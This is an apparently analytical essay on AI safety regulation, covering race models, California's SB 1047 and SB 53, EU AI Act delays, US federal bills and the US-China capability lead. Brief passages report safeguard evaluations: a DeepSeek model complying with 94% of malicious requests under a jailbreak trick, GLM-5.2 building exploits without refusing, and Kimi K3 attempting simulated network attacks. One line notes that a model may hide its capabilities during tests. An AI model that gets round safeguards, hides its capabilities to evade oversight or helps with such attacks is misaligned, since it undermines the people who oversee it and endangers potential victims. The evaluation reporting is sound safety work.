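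Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, propose a neater solution in which each team can offer to be careful before the race begins. The agreement holds only if both teams offer. The other team or an outside institution punishes a team that breaks the agreement, but not one that openly refuses to sign.

The most successful signatories in the model are careful with other signatories and reckless with everyone else. At q = 0.6, two of these signatories earn 1 each, while a team that refuses to sign always meets a reckless rival and earns only 0.6, so signing spreads. At q = 0.1, two signatories still earn 1 each, but refusers earn 1.35, so signing dies out. If signing doesn't itself lower a team's payoff, it spreads only when q is above 1 − 1/s, the same point above which careful development is better for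 the teams. Only the teams need to know the risk in advance, and they reveal it by their choices.

The solution needs effective punishment. When punishing is burdensome and not very effective, some teams in the model sign and then cheat. The White House accord has no legal penalty, so it lacks the most important part of the scheme. SB 53 is closer, because it fines companies that break their own frameworks, but it also requires them to have one. The model also covers only agreements between two teams. In a larger race, one refusal might release everyone else from their promises. Pause pledges that depend on what competitors do have much the same weakness.

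### Adding harm to people outside the race

The case for leaving low-risk teams alone depends heavily on who suffers when something goes wrong. In the basic model, only the reckless team bears the loss. Han and colleagues also tried spreading the loss to its rival and found the same two bounds, because a careful team losing to a reckless one has almost nothing left to lose. They never extend the loss to people outside the race. In the paper on incentives, they say AI risk is "more directed towards individual developers or users than collective ones".

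That may be true of a faulty product, but not of an engineered virus or an attack on a power grid. The following extension, which is not in their papers, adds harm to outsiders. Suppose that each reckless team's disaster costs outsiders d times what a careful team earns, measured over the same unit of time. If every team is reckless, society's average result per team becomes

s(1 − q) − qd

Reckless development is better for society only if this is greater than 1, which requires

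q < (s − 1)/(s + d)

With d = 0, this is the original bound. The table shows how quickly it falls when s = 1.5.

| Harm to outsiders (d) | Recklessness is better for society below | Result per team at q = 0.1, if all are reckless |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 1.35 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.005 | −8.65 |

The upper bound stays at 0.78, because the teams don't bear the outsiders' losses and so have no reason to change their behaviour. When d = 10, a rule is useful from 0.04 to 0.78, where the range previously started at 0.33. At q = 0.1, the punishment that left each team 0.35 worse off in the original model now brings society a net gain of 0.65 per team. The overreach argument still holds for small or contained harms, but it is much weaker for the catastrophes that worry supporters of early standards.

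Voluntary commitments work badly in the added range, where q is between 0.04 and 0.33, because teams are still better off refusing to sign and outsiders bear the harm. A government would have to use a binding rule or make developers pay for the harm they cause others. Making them pay would correct the teams' incentives if they could pay in full, but a company can't pay more than it owns, as the patients who sued DuPont found when Vitek went bankrupt.

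Outsiders also gain from AI, so counting only their losses would be unfair. Suppose they gain 9 for every 1 the teams earn, and lose those gains too in a disaster. With d = 10, the bound then rises from 0.04 to 0.20. People who expect AI to cure diseases soon can therefore accept the extension and still oppose a strict standard, if they think the benefits are large compared with the possible harm and carelessness would bring those benefits sooner.

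The speed advantage also matters. At s = 1.5, careful teams take 50% longer than reckless ones, which would be a very heavy burden for a safety rule to impose. A reporting duty might make them take 2% longer. The first bound would then be about 0.02 even if outsiders suffered no harm, so a light duty that worked would do more harm than good only in a narrow range of cases.

Han and colleagues assume that precautions always work. If a rule directed so much effort at the wrong risks that it only halved the chance of disaster, the bound for s = 1.5 and d = 10 would rise from 0.04 to about 0.08. A rule that did nothing about the real dangers would be a pure loss at any level of risk.

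## Preventing political backlash and keeping a standard correctable

Han and colleagues' models leave out politics. In them, the only harm from a needless government rule is some lost output. In a real legislature, an ambitious bill can also unite its opponents, who may stay organised after it fails and fight milder bills.

Amodei thinks this happened in California. In a statement of 7 December 2026, translated into Chinese in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏* (2026), he argues that AI safety advocates pushed too strong a bill in 2024 and made it too partisan. He thinks they unintentionally strengthened the anti-regulation coalition that shaped AI policy for the next two years. Nobody can test whether a milder bill would have avoided this, so the best evidence is how opponents behaved when legislators offered them something weaker.

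### California's SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", defined as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The term also included similar harm from a model doing something that would be a crime if a person did it, and other harms of comparable severity.

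The bill would have required developers to have a safety protocol, cybersecurity and a shutdown capability before training a model. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, they would have had to hire an outside auditor every year.

The main dispute was over how sure a developer had to be that its model was safe. Earlier versions of the bill asked for "reasonable assurance", and opponents said developers would have to prove that no possible use could end in catastrophe. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) points out that the bill explicitly ruled this out. Legislators still changed the wording to "reasonable care", a standard courts have applied for hundreds of years. Brookings thinks the change probably made the bill less rigorous but easier for courts to interpret.

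Anthropic wrote two letters about the bill. In the first, of 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) said it would support the bill only if legislators amended it. It objected that the state could sue a developer before any harm had occurred, for failing to meet standards that a new agency would help to define. Nobody yet knew the best practices, and Anthropic's own safety policy had turned out to be ambiguous the first time the company applied it to a product. The letter proposed three rules instead:

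1. Each developer publishes a safety plan and decides what goes in it.
2. Before any harm, the state acts mainly against developers that publish no plan, fail to carry it out or lie about it.
3. If a catastrophe happens and a poor plan contributed to it, the developer shares the liability.

Legislators adopted many of Anthropic's amendments and dropped the new agency. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain of this. It still worried that auditors would have to judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, and that the attorney general could seek a court order before any harm occurred. Brookings says the attorney general could sue only once harm was imminent or had happened, and regrets the change. The accounts differ because this limit applied to the main fines but not to court orders.

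The Assembly approved the bill by 49 votes to 15, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. Newsom (2024) vetoed it on 29 September. He complained that the bill overreached by applying strict standards to large models even when they did harmless work. He also objected that it covered too little, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous and a law that left them out could give the public "a false sense of security". He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

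Some opponents would probably have opposed the bill however it was amended. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) asked for a veto a week after the main concessions, calling the requirements premature. Amodei says he tried to persuade other AI companies to soften their position and nearly succeeded, but they decided the amended bill was still too strict. He also says one investor made mafia-style threats to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright.

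Newsom was more open to persuasion. He had signed more than a dozen narrower AI bills in the previous month, and a year later he signed SB 53. SB 1047's ambition probably helped lead to its veto, because Newsom wanted something different. It is much less clear that SB 1047 created the coalition of 2025 and 2026, since AI companies and their investors had far more money at stake by then and might have organised anyway. The criticism is not hindsight, though. Amodei made a similar one at the time, telling Newsom that the bill's supporters had paid too little attention to needless burdens until very late.

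SB 53, the 2025 transparency law, was narrower. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened it after pressure from the technology industry. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) explains that late amendments also reduced the number of employees protected by its whistleblower rules. Amodei says that Anthropic had drafted something stronger, but that the bill's authors had to compromise until at least one other large AI company would stay neutral.

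The result closely resembles the first two rules in Anthropic's July letter without the third, which Anthropic called the core of its proposal. Amodei had warned about this combination in his August letter, because a company that faces only public disapproval can publish a very weak plan.

The failure of SB 1047 also delayed audits. Its yearly audits would have begun in January 2026, but the first state audits will now begin in Illinois in 2028. However, Amodei credits SB 53 with making it possible to push for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. This partly supports starting small, although much alarming evidence about AI emerged in the same period and may also have helped.

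### The delay of the EU AI Act

The EU passed its ambitious law and then postponed much of it. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, with its duties due to start in stages over the next three years. In 2026 legislators changed some of the dates:

| Duties | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on unacceptable uses | February 2025 | No change |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | No change |
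| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The pressure for delay had several sources. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission refused within days, then proposed a delay itself in November. The Trump administration was also attacking European technology rules in general. The EU had also fallen behind on the technical standards meant to tell companies how to comply with the high-risk rules.

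The duties on frontier developers were not postponed, even though some of the richest companies in the world disliked them. The postponed rules were the broad ones, which applied to banks, manufacturers and employers that had never trained a model and gave them all a reason to complain. This suggests that opponents were not simply hostile to all regulation, and that a standard covering a few developers provokes less opposition than one covering every business that uses AI. The comparison is imperfect, because the duties on developers had already started by the time of the Commission's proposal, and it is easier to postpone a rule before anyone has to follow it.

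The delay was partly a sensible correction, because companies can hardly follow a rule before its instructions are finished. But it also rewarded companies for waiting and lobbying, and gave no benefit to those that had spent money early to prepare on time. Companies will remember this when the next deadline approaches.

### The American fight over preemption

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, with no federal standard to replace them, and the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

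The order came less than three months after Newsom signed SB 53. California had replaced an ambitious bill with a disclosure law, and the federal pressure continued anyway. This is fairly good evidence that some opponents would resist any state rule, although much of their complaint was about other laws, such as Colorado's on algorithmic discrimination.

Congress has done no better with a federal rule. On 29 September 2026, the day six companies signed the White House accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a mandatory-review bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before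 release and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority. He said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork of state laws", and warned against legislating hastily.

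Those are objections to overreach, and Cruz said he was working on his own bill about catastrophic risks. But Everett and Gold (2026) reported the same day, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that senators might not introduce anything before the November election. The next day Cruz blocked a fellow Republican's bill to let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Deepfakes already have victims, so that bill wasn't premature. Other Republicans seem more likely to join a majority for a standard. Josh Hawley, for instance, wants mandatory national security tests before release.

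The third episode provoked a backlash from the opposite side. On 16 October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court. The draft would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports.

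Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft bill unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in the House in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, notes that the FRONTIER Act would override much the same state laws, but would require evaluators to meet licensing standards. Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Under the draft, the court would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer and users, but not the harm of allowing its release. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Because the draft would also override state laws, only another act of Congress could make the rules stricter.

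Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied within days that the draft left out some of what the company wanted in law, and promised to revise the preemption wording. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, found this reply inadequate because others will bargain from whatever draft a company circulates. This seems right, whatever Anthropic intended. If legislators believe the most safety-minded developer would accept a weak bill, they have little reason to write a strong one. In December Amodei said the preemption wording was too broad and that he had not read the draft, which his staff had written after requests from congressional offices. He called it one piece of a longer process and regretted that it looked like a complete bill.

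Amodei defends making the government justify a decision to block a model, for example in court. He argues that agencies with unlimited power over releases often become lax because nobody forces them to follow a rigorous process, and that agencies are stricter in practice when they have to explain their decisions. He gives no examples, and an agency that expects to lose in court may stop trying to block models. His argument would be more persuasive if the court had to weigh both kinds of harm.

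Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation, but a bill still needs the president's signature, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Republicans can therefore demand something in return for a standard, most obviously preemption of state laws. Amodei now wants a federal law to be mainly a floor, which states could exceed. A ceiling would do less damage if an agency could raise it later. The worst outcome for supporters of a strong standard would be a weak, fixed ceiling, because they would have given up the state laws and would need another 60 votes to strengthen the federal standard.

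### If nothing is in place when a disaster comes

Supporters of early standards can argue that waiting is politically risky too, even if fear of a backlash seems to be a reason for modest rules, or none for now. After a serious AI disaster, legislators would be under pressure to act within weeks, and they might pass something harsher and worse designed than anything companies had rejected before it. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, has already said that the Senate should return to Washington if a catastrophic event occurs during a recess before the election.

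American drug law is a good test of this argument. In 1937 a company sold the drug sulfanilamide dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and it killed more than 100 people. No federal law required the company to test the product for safety. The Food and Drug Administration could act only because the label called it an elixir, which implied that it contained alcohol, when it contained none. Congress passed a new law the following June.

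That law was stricter than the one legislators had been discussing, because after the deaths they added a requirement that companies show a new drug to be safe before selling it. But the law wasn't rushed, since a reform bill had been before Congress since 1933 and much of the drafting was complete. It also wasn't especially harsh, because a company could normally start selling after 60 days if officials raised no objection. The safety requirement has lasted ever since.

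German nuclear power fits the prediction of a hasty reaction better. In 2010 the government extended the working lives of the country's reactors. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, it ordered the oldest ones to shut down within days, and by July parliament had voted to close them all by 2022. Courts later found fault with both the shutdown order and the closure law, and the government agreed to pay the operators about €2.4 billion. However, Germany already had strict standards for its reactors, and they did not prevent a harsh reaction to an accident in another country.

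Two cases can't establish a general rule, but they count against the simple version of the argument, that an early standard protects against a severe one later. The plans legislators already had seem to have mattered more. The Americans had a bill they had revised for years, and the Germans returned to a plan to abandon nuclear power that a previous government had made law in 2002. If AI follows the same pattern, a bill that fails today could still shape the law after a disaster. That is a reason to draft carefully even when a bill has little chance of passing, and to worry about which drafts are in circulation.

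### Building a standard that can be corrected

In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic recommended very adaptable regulation because risks were growing quickly and methods for reducing them were still changing. It thought detailed rules might make sense in as little as two or three years. Legislators have several ways to write a law that can change that quickly, but each also gives lobbyists another chance to weaken it.

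A sunset clause suits a rule based on a guess, because supporters have to win a vote to renew it once there is more evidence. As the earlier calculation about repeal showed, this helps only if the decision follows the evidence, and it often doesn't. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. A useful AI rule could instead expire, since its opponents would only need to block the renewal vote.

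The sunset date also has to leave legislators time to learn from the law. California will publish its first yearly report on AI incidents in 2027, so a two-year sunset on SB 53 would have forced legislators to decide on renewal with one report at most. In a federal law, preemption should expire on the same day as the duties. Otherwise the duties could lapse while states were still barred from replacing them.

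Scheduled reviews are a gentler option, in which officials examine the rule at fixed intervals and recommend changes while it stays in force. The reviews may be late, or legislators may ignore them. The Clean Air Act requires the US Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air quality standards every five years, and the agency has missed the deadline so often that campaigners regularly sue it. A deadline is at least more useful if outsiders can enforce it in court. Requiring legislators to vote on the recommendations would also help, because they would then have to defend a decision to do nothing.

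An agency with power over a threshold can change it without going back to the legislature. SB 1047 would have let California's Government Operations Agency reset the compute threshold every year from 2027, with the approval of the Board of Frontier Models. If the agency failed to act, the old threshold would have stayed in force, which is a sensible precaution. But the agency could not have changed the separate requirement that a model cost more than $100 million to train, so a dangerous model that cost less would have been exempt however low the agency set the compute threshold. Anthropic's July letter had proposed that the agency be able only to raise the threshold. That would have protected small companies from a zealous regulator, but it would also have prevented officials from lowering a threshold that was set too high. Whoever appoints the board can also quietly weaken the law by choosing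 members who will approve a high threshold.

A safe harbour treats a company as complying with a general duty if it follows an approved method. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models works roughly like this. Legislators can leave the duty alone for decades while experts revise the method, and companies get the certainty that a vague duty lacks. But once the method goes out of date, a company may keep running a recommended test that it knows no longer detects anything, because doing so protects it in court. Approval should therefore expire unless someone renews it, and it should not protect a company that knew of a danger the method missed. Companies will also lobby for the approved method to match what they already do.

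A capability trigger starts a duty when a model shows a particular ability. For example, a law could require stronger protection of model weights once a model can build working cyberattacks without expert help. This partly resolves the dispute over timing. People who doubt that such models will arrive soon lose little by accepting the rule, since it won't apply if they are right, and people who expect them won't have to win a new vote in an emergency. According to Parekh, Amodei in September considered limiting the computing power used for research, but now prefers capability thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. OpenAI's leaders have also called for shared limits on capability that would rise as safeguards improve, though they don't say who would enforce them.

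A trigger works only if the test behind it is reliable. A developer may choose an easy test or run it badly, and a model may hide what it can do, so someone other than the developer has to run the test. An agency also has to be able to replace the test, since Claude Mythos Preview outgrew most of Anthropic's security tests in a single generation. Legislators can also set the trigger so high that it takes effect too late. Anthropic's leaked draft came close to this by requiring an imminent risk of mass harm before the government could act. By then the model might already be in use or stolen.

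Sunsets, reviews and capability triggers also differ in what happens when politicians can't agree, as is normal in Washington. A sunset removes the rule, while a review leaves it as it was. A capability trigger makes it stricter as models improve, without another vote. People who worry more about a needless rule should prefer a sunset, and those who worry more about a late one should prefer a trigger. A legislature could reasonably use both, with a sunset on expensive paperwork and a trigger for the duties that matter most if the models become dangerous.

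## Judging the claim that standards give rivals the lead

A trigger that tightens as models improve would slow American developers just when their models mattered most, and many opponents of standards think China would benefit. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said that America should beat China by out-innovating it, without European-style rules. OpenAI and Google have told the US government much the same, as Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, documents. The argument has four steps, and it needs all of them:

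1. Standards slow developers at home. For this to be true, a duty has to hold up work that the company can't carry on in the meantime.
2. Rivals do not slow down. They must face no comparable rules of their own, and must not depend on copying the models that the standard delays.
3. The lead passes to the rival. The delay has to be longer than the lead, and the rival has to be able to go further once it has caught up.
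4. The new leader cares less about safety or liberty, and this does more harm than the standard prevented.

Anthropic, which supports standards, gives the best defence of the last step. Its *2028* (2026) argues that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI could remove this limit. It also points out that if a Chinese developer had built Claude Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government would have had first use of the model's ability to break into American infrastructure. A short head start can be valuable to defenders too. With access to Mythos Preview, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

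### How long the lead is

Testers measure the lead in months by giving the same tasks to many models, combining the results into one scale, and finding when an American model first did as well as the latest Chinese one. Epoch AI has done this for general ability since 2023. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, has evaluated individual Chinese models, most fully in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

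| Chinese models | Ability tested | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| All leading models since 2023 | General | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April 2026 | General | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 | General | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 |

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found something similar. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro match closed models that came out four to seven months earlier, whereas the gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. That result comes from 70 tests of narrow skills, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, notes that the gap is somewhat longer on extended attacks. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.)

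Whether a rival appears to have taken the lead depends a lot on the test. When the Chinese company Moonshot released its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best American models at front-end coding on the ranking site Arena. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 got through an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, against 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 exploit tasks, it never ran its own code on the target, while the best American models did so in about 20.

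Public tests tend to understate how far a follower lags, because developers can train for them. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag of open-weight models at 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 on public ones. Z.ai, for instance, said that GLM-5.2's coding fell roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But on an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, CAISI scored it at 42% against 61% for Opus 4.8, and judged it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

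Analysts must also choose how to convert a gap in scores into months. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a Chinese model rarely scores exactly the same as an American one, so the analyst has to pick the next model above or below it, or fit smooth curves to both countries' results. Epoch AI's own figures show how much this choice can matter. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months, or 8 index points, behind the best closed ones. But the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months.

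Percentages are a worse measure of the lead. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford's 2026 AI Index declared the gap "effectively closed" because the top American model led by only 2.7% in March. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% and called it the lowest on record, although Stanford's figure was lower. Neither figure shows how long a Chinese company would take to catch up.

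A fair estimate of the American lead over China in mid-2026 is six to eight months in general ability and a little less in cyber skills. These figures mostly compare released models, so they may miss a longer lead in the models American companies use internally. The lead may also be growing again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a gap of up to nine months.

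### What a delay would cost

The following calculation is an illustration, with invented delays. Suppose a country starts with a lead of L months and its developers have to wait n times for w months each. A share f of the delay also slows rivals, because they copy the frontier and have to wait for something new to copy. Then

remaining lead = L − n × w × (1 − f)

With two waits of three months each, the results are:

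| Lead at the start (L) | Rivals copy nothing (f = 0) | Half the delay slows rivals too (f = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0 | 3 months |
| 7 months | 1 month | 4 months |
| 18 months | 12 months | 15 months |

Epoch AI puts the average lead at seven months, while Anthropic thinks democracies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, with a midpoint of 18. The race argument is a serious objection to long waits if the lead is short and rivals make their own progress, but a weak one otherwise.

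The formula also treats each wait as a complete stop, although research would continue during Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates a total delay of about two months, which would shrink a six-month lead to four months if f = 0 and to five if f = 0.5. But a wait that applies to every new generation of models would reduce the lead each time, and the number of waits could grow from two to six.

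Nobody has measured f, but there is some reason to think it is well above zero. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and The Decoder thinks the weak cyber results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 lend the accusation some support. A rival that only copied could catch up but never overtake, because it would then have nothing left to copy. To take the lead, Chinese developers would have to do original work at the frontier. They have talented researchers and may well be able to, but following closely doesn't prove it. Stopping them from copying would lengthen the lead, but it would also lower f, so each later wait would use up more of that lead.

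Disclosure duties barely affect this calculation. The compliance estimate for New York's RAISE Act was about one full-time employee, who can write reports while everyone else keeps working. Even if the paperwork delayed four releases a year by three days each, the total would be 12 days. Someone who opposes SB 53 because of China therefore needs a further argument, such as that disclosure laws lead to waits or that published reports help Chinese developers catch up.

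### "Mutually Assured Deregulation"

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls the policy of dropping safety rules to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice". It assumes that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow developers enough to matter, and that winning the race without safeguards makes a country safer. Abiri rejects all three. If every country drops its rules, each loses its own protections and is exposed to everyone else's carelessly built models.

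On the first assumption, Abiri argues that AI spreads too quickly for anyone to keep a lead. Training a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later. Researchers publish their methods and take what they know to new employers, and models leak. A country that drops its safety rules therefore accepts lasting risks for a lead of a few months.

This is a good reply to anyone who expects permanent dominance, but supporters of the race argument can use the same point, because a lead of only a few months would leave little time for safety work. The answer depends on why the lead is short. If rivals keep up by copying, f is high and the leader loses little by waiting, which supports Abiri's argument. If they keep up through their own research, f is low. Abiri also accepts that a temporary lead could be worth having if it brought something decisive, and the Firefox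 repairs suggest that a few months can be useful even without a decisive result.

Abiri's evidence on the second assumption comes mostly from other industries. Britain's financial regulator lets firms try out new products under supervision, which cut the average time to get authorised by 40%. After Congress reformed American drug regulation in 1992, the median review time for a new drug eventually fell from 26.6 months to 9.9. These cases show that a regulator with clear procedures and enough staff can be much quicker than one without. But even 9.9 months is longer than the whole American lead in AI. Abiri concedes that badly designed rules, such as the Dodd-Frank banking law, can cause real delay.

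The reply to the third assumption is the most persuasive. A government that can steal a model doesn't need to build one, and a developer in a hurry is more likely to guard its model weights badly. One theft could wipe out a lead that took years to build. A duty to protect weights may therefore preserve more of the lead than it takes away, and people who worry mainly about China have as much reason to want it as people who worry about safety. This argument doesn't extend to a 90-day wait, so Abiri's case is stronger for some standards than for others.

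### When a race makes developers less careful

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, modelled the race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses how careful to be, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest skill minus care wins, and its AI avoids disaster with a probability equal to its care. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team regards a rival's safe victory as being as bad as a disaster.

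Suppose that everyone knows everyone's skill and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader's care is s, the second team can win only by being less careful than s − Δ, so overtaking is worth at most about s − Δ to it. Accepting defeat is worth (1 − e)s. It will leave the leader alone if s − Δ is no more than (1 − e)s, which means that

s ≤ Δ / e

The leader can therefore take more care if its lead is longer or the enmity between the teams is weaker. With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity, its level of care can be only 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity were half as strong, the leader could double its care to 0.6, and the chance of disaster would fall to 40%.

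More competitors usually make things worse, because the two best teams are then likely to be closer together. Their average gap is μ/(n + 1) for n teams, which falls from a third of μ with two teams to a sixth with five. Knowledge also makes things worse. If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each chooses a care of μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the average chances of disaster are:

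| Number of teams | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Everyone knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

A team that knows it is just behind also knows how little care it has to give up to win, and the leader has to respond. A team that knows it is far ahead can be more careful, but on average this does not offset the care lost in close races. Both effects are much weaker when skill varies a lot compared with how much being careful slows a team. For example, if μ is greater than n × e, teams that know nothing take full care however many competitors they have. More teams can even help slightly if enmity is very low and each team knows only its own skill, because the best of many teams is likely to be skilled enough to take more care.

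The model supports Anthropic's warning that a neck-and-neck race would discourage both companies and governments from taking precautions. But it also implies that a lead makes people safer only if the leader gives up some of it to take more care, and nothing guarantees that the leader will. The American lead in cyber skills was longer in 2025 than in mid-2026, and Congress did not use it to pass a standard.

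The leading American company's closest competitor is probably another American company. If the nearest American competitor is one month behind and the nearest Chinese one is seven, a leader acting alone can spend only a month on extra precautions before it loses the lead. A standard that binds every American developer would slow the domestic competitor too, giving the leader closer to seven months. This is the best answer to the race argument, because it means that a national standard can make American developers safer without giving China the lead, as long as the standard delays them by less than the gap with China.

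The model has one race with one winner, and every precaution in it slows a developer down. Real developers can take some precautions, such as reporting incidents, with almost no loss of speed.

### What China requires of its own developers

China regulates its AI companies too. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require companies offering generative AI to the public to file details of their algorithms, pass security assessments and follow "core socialist values". Officials dropped a broader licensing requirement from the draft, and Abiri cites scholars who attribute this leniency partly to competition with America. Since September 2025 China has also required labels on AI-generated content. A voluntary national framework published that month covers loss of control over AI.

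China's 2023 rules caused delays at first. Baidu held back its chatbot, Ernie Bot, for about six months while regulators assessed it. Later applicants had an easier time, and officials had registered 346 services by March 2025. Although much of this review concerns political content, it still matters to the race argument because a company loses the same time either way. But the rules apply to public services, so a developer can train a stronger model and use it internally without waiting. The rules show that Beijing is willing to slow its companies down, but they don't limit how fast those companies can do research.

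China might agree to slow down further. Amodei, who favours safety talks with China, praises the White House for taking steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Anthropic expects such talks to go best when America has a large lead. That may be true, but a country far behind could suspect that any limit was meant to keep it behind.

### How careful Chinese developers are

Anthropic says that only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025, and that none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. It also cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it is useful to check its claims against results that other organisations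 have published since then.

The test results for Chinese models' safeguards are mixed. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers used published tricks to get around its refusals. It answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did, but less often than other Chinese models. When testers asked it to build exploits without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks either. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, without any extra filters that Z.ai may use in its own service. The American models were tested with their filters on. The comparison is still fair for judging misuse, because anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can run it the same way.

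Chinese AI developers' practices may also be improving. According to KrASIA, Z.ai said in August 2026 that it would delay the public release of GLM-5.3 by about two weeks for security checks, and would at first limit its most sensitive cyber functions to selected partners and verified users. A company that cared only about winning would not have done this. Some developers outside China are careless too, since xAI and Mistral failed the AI Safety Index along with DeepSeek.

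The evidence supports the claim that the leading Chinese developers take fewer precautions than the leading American ones, though the 94% figure overstates the difference for GLM-5.2. The Chinese developers also tend to publish their model weights, which adds to the danger. Kimi K3 completed the entire simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model within two weeks of its launch, while American models were still clearly ahead. An American lead gives defenders a few months to prepare for such a model, but it doesn't stop a developer in second place from releasing one.

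## Restricting developers in rival countries

A country that worries about losing its lead can also slow its rivals down. The United States does this mainly through export controls, which limit sales of chips, chipmaking equipment or related technology to named countries or firms. A developer can meet a conduct standard by being careful, but export controls deny a Chinese company the same chips however thoroughly it tests its models. The controls may give the United States more time, but they give Chinese developers no reason to be more careful.

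A government can restrict a foreign developer at several points. This is how far American law reached on 9 December 2026:

| Point of restriction | What it is meant to prevent | American law |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Buying the processors that train models | Bans the best chips; allows Nvidia's H200 case by case |
| Chipmaking equipment | Making equivalent processors in China | Covers the most advanced machines; gaps remain for older ones and for repairs |
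| Remote use | Renting the chips in a third country | Requires a licence, under a rule of November 2026 |
| Access to models | Using American models, including for AI research | Leaves it mostly to each company |
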